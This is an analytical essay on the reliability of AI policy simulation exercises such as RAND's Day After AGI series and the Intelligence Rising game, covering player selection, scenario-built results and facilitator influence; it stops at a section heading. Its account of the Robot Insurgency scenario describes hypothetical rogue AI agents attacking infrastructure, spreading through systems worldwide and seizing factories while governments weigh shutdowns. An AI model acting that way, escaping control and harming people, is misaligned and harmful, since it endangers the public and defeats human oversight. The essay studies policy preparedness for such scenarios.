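# How reliable are the lessons of small, repeated AI policy simulation exercises?

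## What are AI policy simulation exercises, and what are their lessons used for?

An AI policy simulation exercise is a role-playing session in which a small group of people act as governments or AI companies and respond to an imagined crisis or race over advanced AI. Research groups repeat the same exercise with different groups of people, record what the players argue about and decide, and publish lessons for policymakers. Each session with one group is a *run*, and all of one team's runs of the same exercise form a *series*. Two series have detailed published accounts. One is the "Day After AGI" exercises, run by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that, on one common definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The other series, Intelligence Rising, is a game about states and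 companies competing to build such systems, and grew out of work by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge.

### A run of RAND's Day After AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step a scenario that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each run takes two hours, and its 10 to 16 participants need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a security crisis. Each player takes a post and speaks for its interests but does not have to imitate a real officeholder. The *facilitator*, who leads the run, plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks much like the present one.

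A subject-matter expert opens the first turn by briefing the players on a cyberattack that has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries are reporting similar attacks, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. The players question the expert, and the facilitator then takes them through objectives, options and likely consequences until they have a recommendation for the President. In all four runs, the players discussed who the attacker was. They reasoned that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and call for moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. An attack by a rogue AI agent would instead call for rapid cooperation with China, and the United States could hardly do both.

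The second turn is set a week later. A new briefing confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide, and are now taking control of factories for no known reason. In every run, the players looked for ways to strike back, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The facilitator closes by asking them to reconsider what they recommended in the first turn. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it.

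A notetaker records the discussion, listening for the issues the players had to judge, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they wanted. RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and write an *after-action report*, which describes what happened and what the organisers conclude from it. The Robot Insurgency report lists seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

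RAND had run exercises in this format 52 times by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven of RAND. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a single scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and starts a pandemic. RAND now puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* web page.

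### The Intelligence Rising format

Intelligence Rising is longer and closer to a board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They took almost 200 hours in total, or between four and five hours each on average. Players form four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams represent the United States and China, and the other two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams negotiate with one another and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves the moves all at once, but a team can keep a move secret and have the facilitator resolve it privately.

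Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two free-form "policy actions", such as recruiting foreign researchers, blockading Taiwan or proposing a treaty. The limit forces players to prioritise. The team also assigns its research capacity to projects on a *technology tree*, a chart of imagined AI advances in which earlier steps unlock later ones. The tree used in the 43 games has one lane for language and world-modelling systems and another for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top level is "radically transformative AI", with effects on society comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. New applications bring "concerns", which are harms that players can try to reduce. Scores track each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and a shared score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. A team that builds radically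 transformative AI must roll dice to learn whether it is safe.

*Adjudication* means deciding the outcome of players' actions, whether by rules, dice, a model or a person's judgement. Intelligence Rising combines rules and dice with a good deal of judgement by the facilitator. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress. Larger exercises often give the job to a *white cell*, a group of non-players who also supply the events between turns. RAND's format needs much less adjudication because its designers prepare the crisis for both turns in advance.

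These formats have no settled names. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming initiative at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, defines a wargame as having human players, rules, consequences for what the players do, and an immersive scenario. She concedes that this "beautiful academic definition" does not match how people have used the word historically. Under her definition, a wargame need not be about war. Intelligence Rising qualifies, although its creators call it a tabletop exercise. RAND's two-hour sessions are tabletop exercises in the narrower sense of guided discussions in which participants respond in role to an imagined situation as it unfolds.

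### Why researchers turn to games

Nobody has had to manage an AGI crisis, so there are no past cases to compare. Smith and colleagues add that experts do not agree on what AGI is, and that US policy on it will probably develop more in response to incidents than in anticipation of them. They argue that by watching informed people try to break a problem down in a game, researchers can explore it before they know which factors matter or how those factors relate.

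*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), the first paper on Intelligence Rising, gives a more formal test of when role-play suits a problem. Three of its conditions come from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, their options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Two more come from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: large changes are likely, and the decision makers are in conflict. Where only small changes are likely, forecasters can extrapolate from history. A race to build advanced AI plausibly meets all five conditions. That is a reason to expect other methods to work poorly, but it doesn't show whether the game gives good answers.

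That depends partly on what a game is for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise four purposes that Elizabeth Bartels set out in a 2020 dissertation on games for national security policy:

- *System exploration* games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it might evolve.
- *Alternative conditions* games compare decisions made in different circumstances, to find out what difference the circumstances make.
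- *Innovation* games look for options that break with the status quo.
- *Evaluation* games judge what players do against a normative standard.

RAND's exercises are mostly system exploration, with some innovation in the lists of capabilities and playbooks. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can already trace a cyberattack quickly, and comparing those with the original four would be a step towards alternative conditions. Intelligence Rising is harder to place in the scheme because its creators describe it as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". They want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI as well as to explore plausible futures, and they argue that its open-ended actions make it useful for exploration. Teaching and exploration can conflict, however. Avin and colleagues sped up technological progress in the early game partly to make the setting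 more engaging and dramatic, which is sensible for teaching but complicates learning from the results.

In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advised sponsors that broad, open questions tend to produce areas for future analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Both AI series use very broad questions, so based on this advice, we should expect them to produce something like a list of things to study.

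### Four kinds of claim

The published lessons go well beyond such lists, and they call for very different amounts of evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that an issue came up, because a single accurate note is enough. Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that arose in at least one early game, from espionage to AI and religion. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, players pointed out that a rogue AI agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need another trusted way to talk. Such a point is useful almost regardless of who the players were, because engineers can check afterwards whether the worry is sound.

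Showing that a pattern recurred in play requires records from many runs, complete and comparable enough to count. In the preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) sort the recurring behaviour in their 43 games into twelve clusters. They report that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly gave the deploying team that choice in almost all games. That count is definite, but most of the other patterns are described with words such as "often", "usually" or "in quite a few games", which makes it hard to tell a strong tendency from a few memorable cases. Even exact counts would show only how these players behaved under these rules.

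Showing that a feature of the situation caused a choice is harder still. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players first learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a US company says it has reached AGI and wants government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, conclude from six runs that a participant's view of the advantage of being first "motivated how seriously they considered" options that would help US developers at the risk of destabilising relations with China. That may be right, and the players probably explained themselves that way, but someone who already favours confronting China could for that reason both believe in a first-mover advantage and recommend racing. To tell these explanations apart, organisers would have to vary what players learn about the advantage,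 keep everything else fixed, and compare many groups. Schneider's series on cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command systems had 580 players in about 115 teams. Schneider also drew a conclusion about causes, that cyber operations feed escalation by giving players misplaced confidence and not by creating fear and uncertainty.

The claims that are hardest to support with a game are forecasts of what will happen in the real world. One of the five insights that Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer policymakers is that states and the public "will constantly be catching up" with the last generation of AI, unless governments regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. For a game to support this, its players would have to behave roughly as real leaders would, and its rules would have to respond roughly as the world does. The paper also cites the slow regulation of cars and social media,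 so the forecast does not depend entirely on the games, but it is difficult to say how much 43 games add to it. Others in the field say they do not make such forecasts at all. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the Hoover Institution tells policymakers that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis, though they can show how and why a particular outcome came about.

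### How the lessons travel

Organisers use the exercises to prepare officials and as material for policy advice. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises in RAND's format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session. Based on the discussions, their paper, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, lists as one priority that governments should agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and a literature review to develop a framework for what businesses and civil society can do about AI risks.

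Press coverage can turn a pattern seen in a game into support for a belief about the world. The detailed table in the Intelligence Rising preprint reports that a race among technology companies "almost always" develops when all research is made public. The executive summary omits that condition and reports that a race "generally emerges". In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* quoted the summary's wording under an opening line which said that the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about runaway competition. The game is designed around conditions that resemble a race, so a race in the game is weak evidence that real companies will behave the same way. The article did not mention the biases listed in the paper's methods section. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios of wanting to bring it to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump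 administration.

Three problems affect how much such an audience should trust the lessons. *Selection bias* is error that arises because participants, often recruited from the organisers' networks, differ from the people the lesson is about. A *built-in result* is one that the scenario or rules made likely, whoever played. *Shared authorship* means that the people who designed or facilitated an exercise also report its lessons, and so decide which parts of the play readers hear about.

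## Who takes part, and how does that shape the results?

Selection can skew an exercise when organisers decide whom to invite, when invitees decide whether to come, and when players take on roles. Players often represent someone from a country, party or profession they know only from outside. Fixing one of these problems does little for the other two. A balanced guest list won't produce a balanced group if only enthusiasts accept, and a group of US officials may have a poor idea of how China's leaders think.

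How much harm this does depends on the lesson. Smith and colleagues wanted players with varied backgrounds because they were collecting issues, capabilities and playbooks. For that purpose, variety matters more than whether the group resembles a real cabinet. But organisers also report what players tended to do or favour, and if readers take these reports as a guide to what leaders would do, it matters how closely the players resemble those leaders.

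### The players of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited groups by word of mouth, and concede that their players were "relatively socially clustered" around an interest in AI strategy and AI risks. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences, all of them run by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people work on AI risk. The other 38 games were for groups that already existed:

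| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Half of these 38 games were for students or trainees. There is no category for governments. Some officials may have played as members of other groups, but the series offers little evidence of how a team of serving officials would play.

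The conference games had between 20 and 60 players each, and the other games usually had 8 to 12. On those figures, people at effective altruism conferences made up between a fifth and a half of all players. The players were also concentrated geographically. 21 games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully online.

Payment gives a rough clue to which groups accept. Of the 38 games for existing groups, 21 were paid and 17 unpaid, so more than half of these groups cared enough about the subject to pay for an afternoon of it. The text of the published paper has 22 paid games for existing groups, which would bring the total to 39. The list of games in its appendix shows that 22 of all 43 games had paying clients, but one of those was a conference game.

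Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that at least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge, and that this made the play more realistic. The figure includes people still training to enter the field. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, most were training for such work, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players belonged to one of these groups. Their knowledge probably improved the technical side of the games, but it is less clear whether it helped them act like a president or a chief executive. People who choose a career in AI risk are also more likely than most to believe that advanced AI is near and dangerous.

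That belief weakens some lessons and strengthens others. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that this could reflect players' personal biases, so it is poor evidence that a real government or company would do the same. But no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, even though many players had a background in AI safety. Players who worry about AI more than most people do should have been more willing to wait, so selection bias cannot easily explain this result, although the rules of the game might.

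The facilitators also noticed that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business focused more on governance and markets. Over the four years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk, which tended to focus the games on races and coordination problems. A shift in the topics discussed could therefore be due to a different mix of players.

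### Who advised the President in Robot Insurgency

According to Smith and colleagues, RAND first invited current and former officials whose present or last office had worked significantly on AI policy. It then added agencies whose national security responsibilities AGI might affect. After that, it invited people whom earlier invitees had recommended, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, and people suggested by RAND's own AI policy experts. It chose analysts, from RAND and elsewhere, for their familiarity with AI and its implications for national security.

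Recruiting through recommendations is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people quickly, but people tend to recommend others whom they know and respect, and who often share their view of what matters. An official who thinks that AGI is a distraction is less likely to be recommended and, if invited, less likely to give up two hours for it. The short format, with no preparation, makes it easier for busy people to accept. Smith and colleagues do not report how many people declined, so readers cannot tell how strong this selection effect was.

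They report who came to each run. The officials in their breakdown may be current or former, and "principals" are the most senior.

| Run | Government principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All runs | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

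Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, 6 of the 39 players had government experience. In the third run, 9 of the 12 people advising the President were junior analysts. The breakdown groups RAND's analysts with those from other organisations, so it does not show how many players were colleagues of the organisers.

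The mix of participants affects how to read one of the report's main takeaways, that "participants favored very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whom they blamed for the attack. The takeaway comes from RAND notetakers' records of four conversations in which two-thirds of the speakers were analysts who already knew the subject, and the report has no tally of who favoured what. "Participants" here does not mean "US officials", though the officials in the fourth run may well have agreed.

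This problem affects some findings less than others. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected systems and said that the United States would need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI agent, so both points came up among officials and in a group of mostly junior analysts. Players in only two runs discussed how the public would react. Smith and colleagues do not say which two, so the concern could have come from analysts, officials or both.

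Other exercises in RAND's format have used players closer to the people they portray. In the European sessions of Shamir and colleagues, senior officials played members of the Cabinet, though these roles were still above their own posts. In May 2026, RAND also held a retreat with the Sunnylands estate in California that included a "cyber surprise" exercise. The guests included senior security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties, researchers and leaders from AI laboratories (Sunnylands, 2026). The purpose of the three-day retreat was "securing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", so the people who attended had probably already accepted that goal.

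### Western players as Chinese leaders

In every game of Intelligence Rising, people play the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company. Most players came from the United States and Europe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that many of them were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, and doubted that confident portrayals were necessarily accurate. Even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one US party to playing a president of the other.

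These doubts apply to one of the paper's more striking lessons. The facilitators saw players portray China as "at least as diligent as the United States" about AI safety, and found that when China won the race, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. In the paper's table of recurring patterns, China is typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. The executive summary of the preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues describes China, without mentioning the players, as "generally more consistent and rational" in its efforts to reduce risk.

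There are at least three possible explanations for the pattern. Real Chinese leaders might behave like this. The players, many of whom cared about AI safety, might have given China their own priorities because they knew too little about Chinese politics to give it any others. Or the rules might have made China steadier, since the US team faces an election every two turns and its president can change. The games provide no way to separate these explanations, because nearly everyone who played China brought a similar outlook to the role. The pattern does show that Western players interested in AI can readily imagine a China that takes safety seriously. This counts against the assumption that such a China is unthinkable, but it is hardly evidence of how China's leaders would act.

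Still, the experience changed the facilitators' minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who live in the UK and the United States, write that they have grown "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning'" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They also have other reasons, above all that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe. But insofar as the games changed their view of China, they were responding to other Westerners playing Chinese roles.

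The same caution applies to party politics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that an election that replaces a Democratic US president with a Republican usually disrupts trust and agreements, and tends "to end badly for the world". Players' portrayals of a Republican president varied a good deal, which the paper treats as a sign of real uncertainty about what one would do. It could equally mean that the players knew few Republicans. The paper does not report players' politics, so there is no way to check.

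Expertise may not solve this. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys covering 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. Across 24 questions, the elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. If foreign policy professionals misjudge their compatriots' views on foreign policy, there is little reason to trust their intuitions about the leaders of a rival state.

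Preparation can help with part of the problem. According to War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, students there had to take the Chinese perspective and develop options for seizing Taiwan during a lesson on the Chinese military's capabilities. That teaches them what China could do, but it is harder to learn what its leaders would want to do. Lawfare's *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023) warns against reusing games designed for military questions to study political ones such as deterrence, because the two require different information. Whether China would slow an AI project for safety is also a political question.

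### Does expertise change behaviour?

So far I have assumed that officials would play differently from students or analysts, which researchers have debated for years. In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued for a new style of wargaming. Their own project was SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear conflict. Route Fifty's *Can data-rich war games improve decisions?* (2019) describes it as a way to collect decisions from a much broader set of players than usual, along with basic demographic data about them. Andrew Reddie told the outlet that traditional discussion-based exercises had given the field plenty of theory but little data.

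In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a letter to *Science*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) objected that players unlike real decision-makers will produce irrelevant results, however much data they generate. *Science* printed a response from Reddie's group with the letter. Sandia (2018), one of the US national laboratories that developed SIGNAL, explained in a set of slides how the project planned to handle this problem. It cited research that found some similarity between the biases of politicians and those of other people, and proposed collecting some data from a more representative sample. It also argued that the project is less sensitive to who plays because it studies how outcomes differ when players have different weapons.

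That last argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that news of a threat raises support for a military strike from 40% to 55% among officials, and from 60% to 75% among the public. The two groups are 20 points apart throughout, so a poll of the public would badly misjudge how many officials want a strike. But the news has the same effect on both groups, and an experiment on the public would measure that effect correctly. In symbols, let *E* be support among elites and *P* support among the public, with 1 for people who got the news and 0 for people who did not. The quantity of interest is then

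(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀),

which is zero here. If it is far from zero, ordinary players cannot stand in for elites even in an experiment.

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared published estimates of how political elites and other people respond to the same randomised experiments. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers, and the comparison groups were either the general public or convenience samples, according to a 2022 replication by Guntermann and Lenz. Only 19 of the 162 differences between the groups (11.7%) were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer also found that elites and the public hold similar foreign policy attitudes after adjusting for demographic differences. Kertzer attributes many of the apparent gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than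 elites' expertise, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

This is the best evidence against the critics, but it is weaker than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz point out that many of the paired experiments had no detectable effect on either group. Two groups that don't respond to a treatment will look alike even if they would respond differently to a stronger one, so Guntermann and Lenz want more experiments with real effects before drawing confident conclusions. A difference that fails a significance test can also be real, particularly if few officials took part. Guntermann and Lenz did confirm the second half of Kertzer's work, finding a strong correlation between elite and public decisions and attitudes. But the correlation could be strong even if the two groups always differed by the same amount, like the 20 points in the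 example.

Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, describes five experiments in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, given the chance. But seeking partisan advantage at home is very different from handling an AI crisis, and politicians may have no special expertise in resisting that temptation.

Neither AI series is an experiment. Both report what players did or favoured, which corresponds to the 40% and the 60% in the example, not to the 15-point effect, so Sandia's argument does not support their results. Kertzer's result on attitudes gives them some support, but only if the players resemble officials demographically, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their players as clustering among "younger, more educated, more affluent" people. If Kertzer is right, adding AI experts of the same age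 and background would do little to correct that skew.

Surveys of individuals also miss some of what a group does in a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider argue for wargames as a research method on the grounds that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than survey samples do, and that interaction between players makes the decisions more realistic. In *Article Review 157* (2022), Rachel Tecott, then at the US Naval War College, accepts that this may make games better than surveys but doubts that it makes them good enough. If the imagined stakes are the destruction of cities, it is "still a leap" to conclude that players would behave as policymakers do under such stress, even if the players were the actual policymakers.

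A case from RAND shows how hard it is to learn about the effect of expertise just by comparing groups. In the early 1950s, its mathematicians and its social scientists each built games about nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back, as Emery recounts in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). But the social scientists' game was also much more realistic and engaged its players' emotions, which Emery considers the key difference. Because the groups differed in both profession and game design, the outcomes can't show what effect profession had by itself.

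I think expertise probably matters more for some kinds of lesson than for others. A former deputy secretary knows which agency can order a data centre to disconnect and how long the lawyers will take, and a group without such a person may base its plans on powers the government does not have. None of the experiments above tests that kind of knowledge. There is less reason to think that officials differ from other people in their willingness to take risks or strike first.

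### What organisers can do about it

The easiest remedy is for organisers to state the target population, the people whose behaviour the lesson is about. The Hoover Institution advises that players in a game designed to answer questions should mirror real decision-makers in expertise and demographics, which organisers can only attempt once they have named those decision-makers. For Robot Insurgency, they could be members of the Principals Committee or the much larger group of people who brief them. Analysts are not a fair sample of either group, though they are closer to the second. If the aim is only to collect ideas, organisers can say so and avoid words like "favoured".

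*Quotas* would set how many seats go to each kind of player before invitations go out. RAND used a loose version, scheduling runs for dates when it was confident of getting at least ten people with diverse professional backgrounds. That rule still allowed one run with eleven officials and another with one. A stricter rule might reserve half the seats for people with government experience and cap the number of RAND staff. This would mean fewer runs, since senior officials are scarce and often cancel. Quotas also wouldn't fix the second selection problem, because the officials who fill the reserved seats would still be the ones who wanted to come.

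To see that problem, organisers need to report how many people they approached, how many declined or dropped out, and how they heard of each person. RAND already publishes the order in which it widened its list, so adding the numbers would take little work. Organisers could also ask everyone they invite, including those who decline, how soon they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it will be. Readers should know if the people who accept expect AGI ten years earlier than those who decline. A series that recruits by word of mouth has no list of refusals, but its organisers can record who introduced each group and why the group wanted to play.

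Organisers can assign roles by lot, so that the people most interested in China do not all end up on the China team. This removes one bias, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the players has. To address that, organisers could use *matched groups*, which are alike in age, education and experience of AI but differ in one respect. One set of groups might have China specialists or people who have worked in Chinese institutions on the China team, while the other has the usual players. If both sets portray China as careful about safety, that lesson becomes more credible, but if only the usual players do, the portrayal probably reflects their own views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for similar comparisons on a larger scale, with games in other parts of the world and with other audiences.

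Organisers can also *compare results by type of group* using runs they have already held. Smith and colleagues could report which issues came up among the officials in the fourth run and which only among analysts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could check whether agreements, attacks or defections were more common in the ten games dominated by AI professionals or the 15 dominated by trainees. With so few runs of each type, these comparisons would reveal only large differences, and RAND's small changes to its scenario between runs make comparison harder still. The wider field has not settled the matter either. Reddie (2024), in lecture slides on wargaming, still lists "elite" versus "non-elite" play among the questions of method.

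## What happens when the person running the exercise also designed it?

Even well-chosen players respond to a situation that somebody else wrote. In Intelligence Rising, the people who led the games had also helped to write them. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some that they led together. A RAND research team designed the Robot Insurgency scenario, but RAND's report does not name the facilitators, so readers cannot tell whether the same people ran it.

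A designer who also runs the exercise can steer it when writing the scenario and rules, when prompting the discussion, and when adjudicating the players' actions.

The designer does much of the steering before play begins. In early, free-form versions of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding teams besides the states and leading companies. Teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had few options and rarely had much effect on the outcome. The researchers offer this as one reason a game with so few actors can still be plausible. The same may be true of the real world, but a team that cannot build or regulate AI will have little to do in a game about who builds it first.

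Prompting can influence players more subtly. In a RAND exercise, the players discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, so they have some options before any player has proposed one. In Intelligence Rising, if the teams agree on an AI treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defects. That team might have defected anyway, but by asking, the facilitator reminds every team that it can.

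Facilitators have the most discretion when they adjudicate, because players can attempt almost anything and no rulebook covers it all. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the events of a game depend on the facilitators' background knowledge. They also list as a limitation of their study that the facilitators helped design the game and are therefore "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions".

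A person who runs an exercise they designed can steer the discussion without intending to. Someone who wrote a scenario about losing control of AI knows which remarks bear on that subject, and will tend to follow up on those and not the others.

### Slow governments in Intelligence Rising

In the 43 games, governments repeatedly made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use this pattern to support their warning that states will constantly be catching up with AI. But they explain in the same passage that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states, unless governments act early to regulate AI or anticipate its effects.

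The rules produce this result because each application that a company unlocks can bring new concerns, and unaddressed concerns lower global stability. The government has only two policy actions per turn, and it also wants to use them to attract researchers, spy on its rival or win the next election. While it deals with one concern, companies unlock applications that can bring others. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they had expected. In the paper's example, stability falls from its starting score of 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

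A government team that plays sensibly under these rules will often look reactive. But real governments have thousands of officials who can work on chip exports and disinformation in the same week. The number of games with reactive policy is therefore weak evidence of how governments behave.

The rules left room for early action, so the players could still have revealed something. Some government teams took strong steps on AI safety at first and then turned to other goals, though no rule made them do so. Other government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or pursuing radically transformative AI. Players also struggled to think of inventive regulations, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues take as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. These observations are more informative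 than the headline pattern, though a team of two or three people with no staff and little time may be worse at inventing regulations than a ministry.

The organisers' best defence is that exercises like this reveal what governments would need and do not estimate how often they would fail. On this view, fast-moving companies are a premise of the game, and the lesson is that if companies move this fast, a government that waits for harm to appear will stay behind, so it needs early warning and policies it can use quickly. That lesson is useful, but the paper presents it as an insight into the next ten years of AI, and a reader could easily mistake the premise for a finding.

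### The unknown attacker in Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues' first takeaway is that attribution, meaning identifying who was behind the attack, "emerged as a key analytical need". The scenario made this need obvious, because it withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and RAND invited the players to consider who was responsible. The first decision listed in the report's summary of the scenario is how the players should respond when they are unsure whom to blame. With China, terrorists and a rogue AI all under suspicion, almost any group would want to know who did it, so the fact that all four groups did adds very little to what a reader could have predicted from the scenario.

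Some of the other lessons also come from the scenario. In it, the government considers shutting down digital systems, and the report lists targeted shutdowns as both a capability and a playbook the United States needs. The rogue AI never communicates, and players asked for a better understanding of its motives and psychology.

The players themselves mostly contributed detail. They reasoned that the best responses to different attackers would exclude one another, which explains why attribution would matter so much. They also looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, or isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They pointed out that the government would depend on the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad, to shut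 them down. Some players thought that off switches would have to be physically part of the machines. The runs could have shown how sure players needed to be before they retaliated, but Smith and colleagues do not report this.

RAND's defence is stronger than that of Intelligence Rising because the stated purpose of its exercises is to identify needs. A need can be real even if the scenario was bound to expose it. A fire drill that starts with a blocked staircase will always show that people need another way out, and the building may really lack one. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) criticise traditional wargames in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* but accept that exploratory ones can help show what information policymakers need to reach a decision, and the identity of an attacker is information of that kind.

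The defence does not apply to conclusions about priorities. The fire drill can't show how likely the staircase is to be blocked, or whether the owner should spend the money on sprinklers instead. Likewise, four runs in which the attacker was unknown cannot show that attribution deserves more money than backup communications. Smith and colleagues seem to accept this, since they plan to wait for many more runs of a scenario before judging which policies are best. Their idea of giving future players a way to attribute the attack quickly would also help, because those players' first requests would not be the result of not knowing who the attacker was.

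### Which patterns did the rules produce?

One way to test whether a result was built into an exercise's design is to ask what players would have had to do to avoid it. In Robot Insurgency, they would have had to lose interest in who had attacked the country. In Intelligence Rising, a government would have had to use scarce actions on problems that had not yet arisen, which is unlikely but possible.

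Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this test easier to apply than most organisers do. Their preprint has a table that pairs most of the recurring patterns with the game mechanics behind them. They do not sort the patterns by how far the rules produced them, but the table contains enough detail to attempt it:

| Pattern in play | Mechanic behind it | How far built in |
|---|---|---|
| Elections often preoccupy the United States | The US team faces an election every two turns | Built-in |
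| Full nationalisation of AI companies works better in China | The facilitator requires extra checks from the US team | Built-in |
| Stability falls as new AI applications spread | Unmitigated concerns lower the stability score | Built-in |
| Government policy is reactive | Companies create concerns faster than two actions per turn can address | Partly |
| Companies race when all research is public | Research capacity lets companies advance along the tree | Partly |
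| Teams defect from agreements on advanced AI | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply | Partly |
| The team in second place attacks the leader | Victory conditions and scores for hard and cyber power | Partly |
| The Chinese government and company teams act as one | They start as separate teams, with no instruction to merge | Open |
| US company teams sometimes refuse to develop autonomous weapons | The technology tree includes the weapons, but companies can decline | Open |

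A pattern that the design left open reveals something about the players, but it is not necessarily true of the world. The Chinese teams may have merged because Western players assume that Chinese companies obey the state. The US team's elections reveal nothing about the players, because the team would have had elections whoever was playing.

It is harder to tell whether the game's design explains why no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered teams that choice, which should, if anything, have encouraged them to wait. The rules also allow restraint, since players in some games paused development before reaching the top of the technology tree, often with good results. But by the time a team can deploy, its rivals are often about to do the same, and the game is nearly over. A team that waits gives up its chance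 of winning and may never see the benefit. The design therefore partly produces the result, and a game that continued for several turns after the decision would better test whether players are unwilling to wait.

### The power to decide what happens

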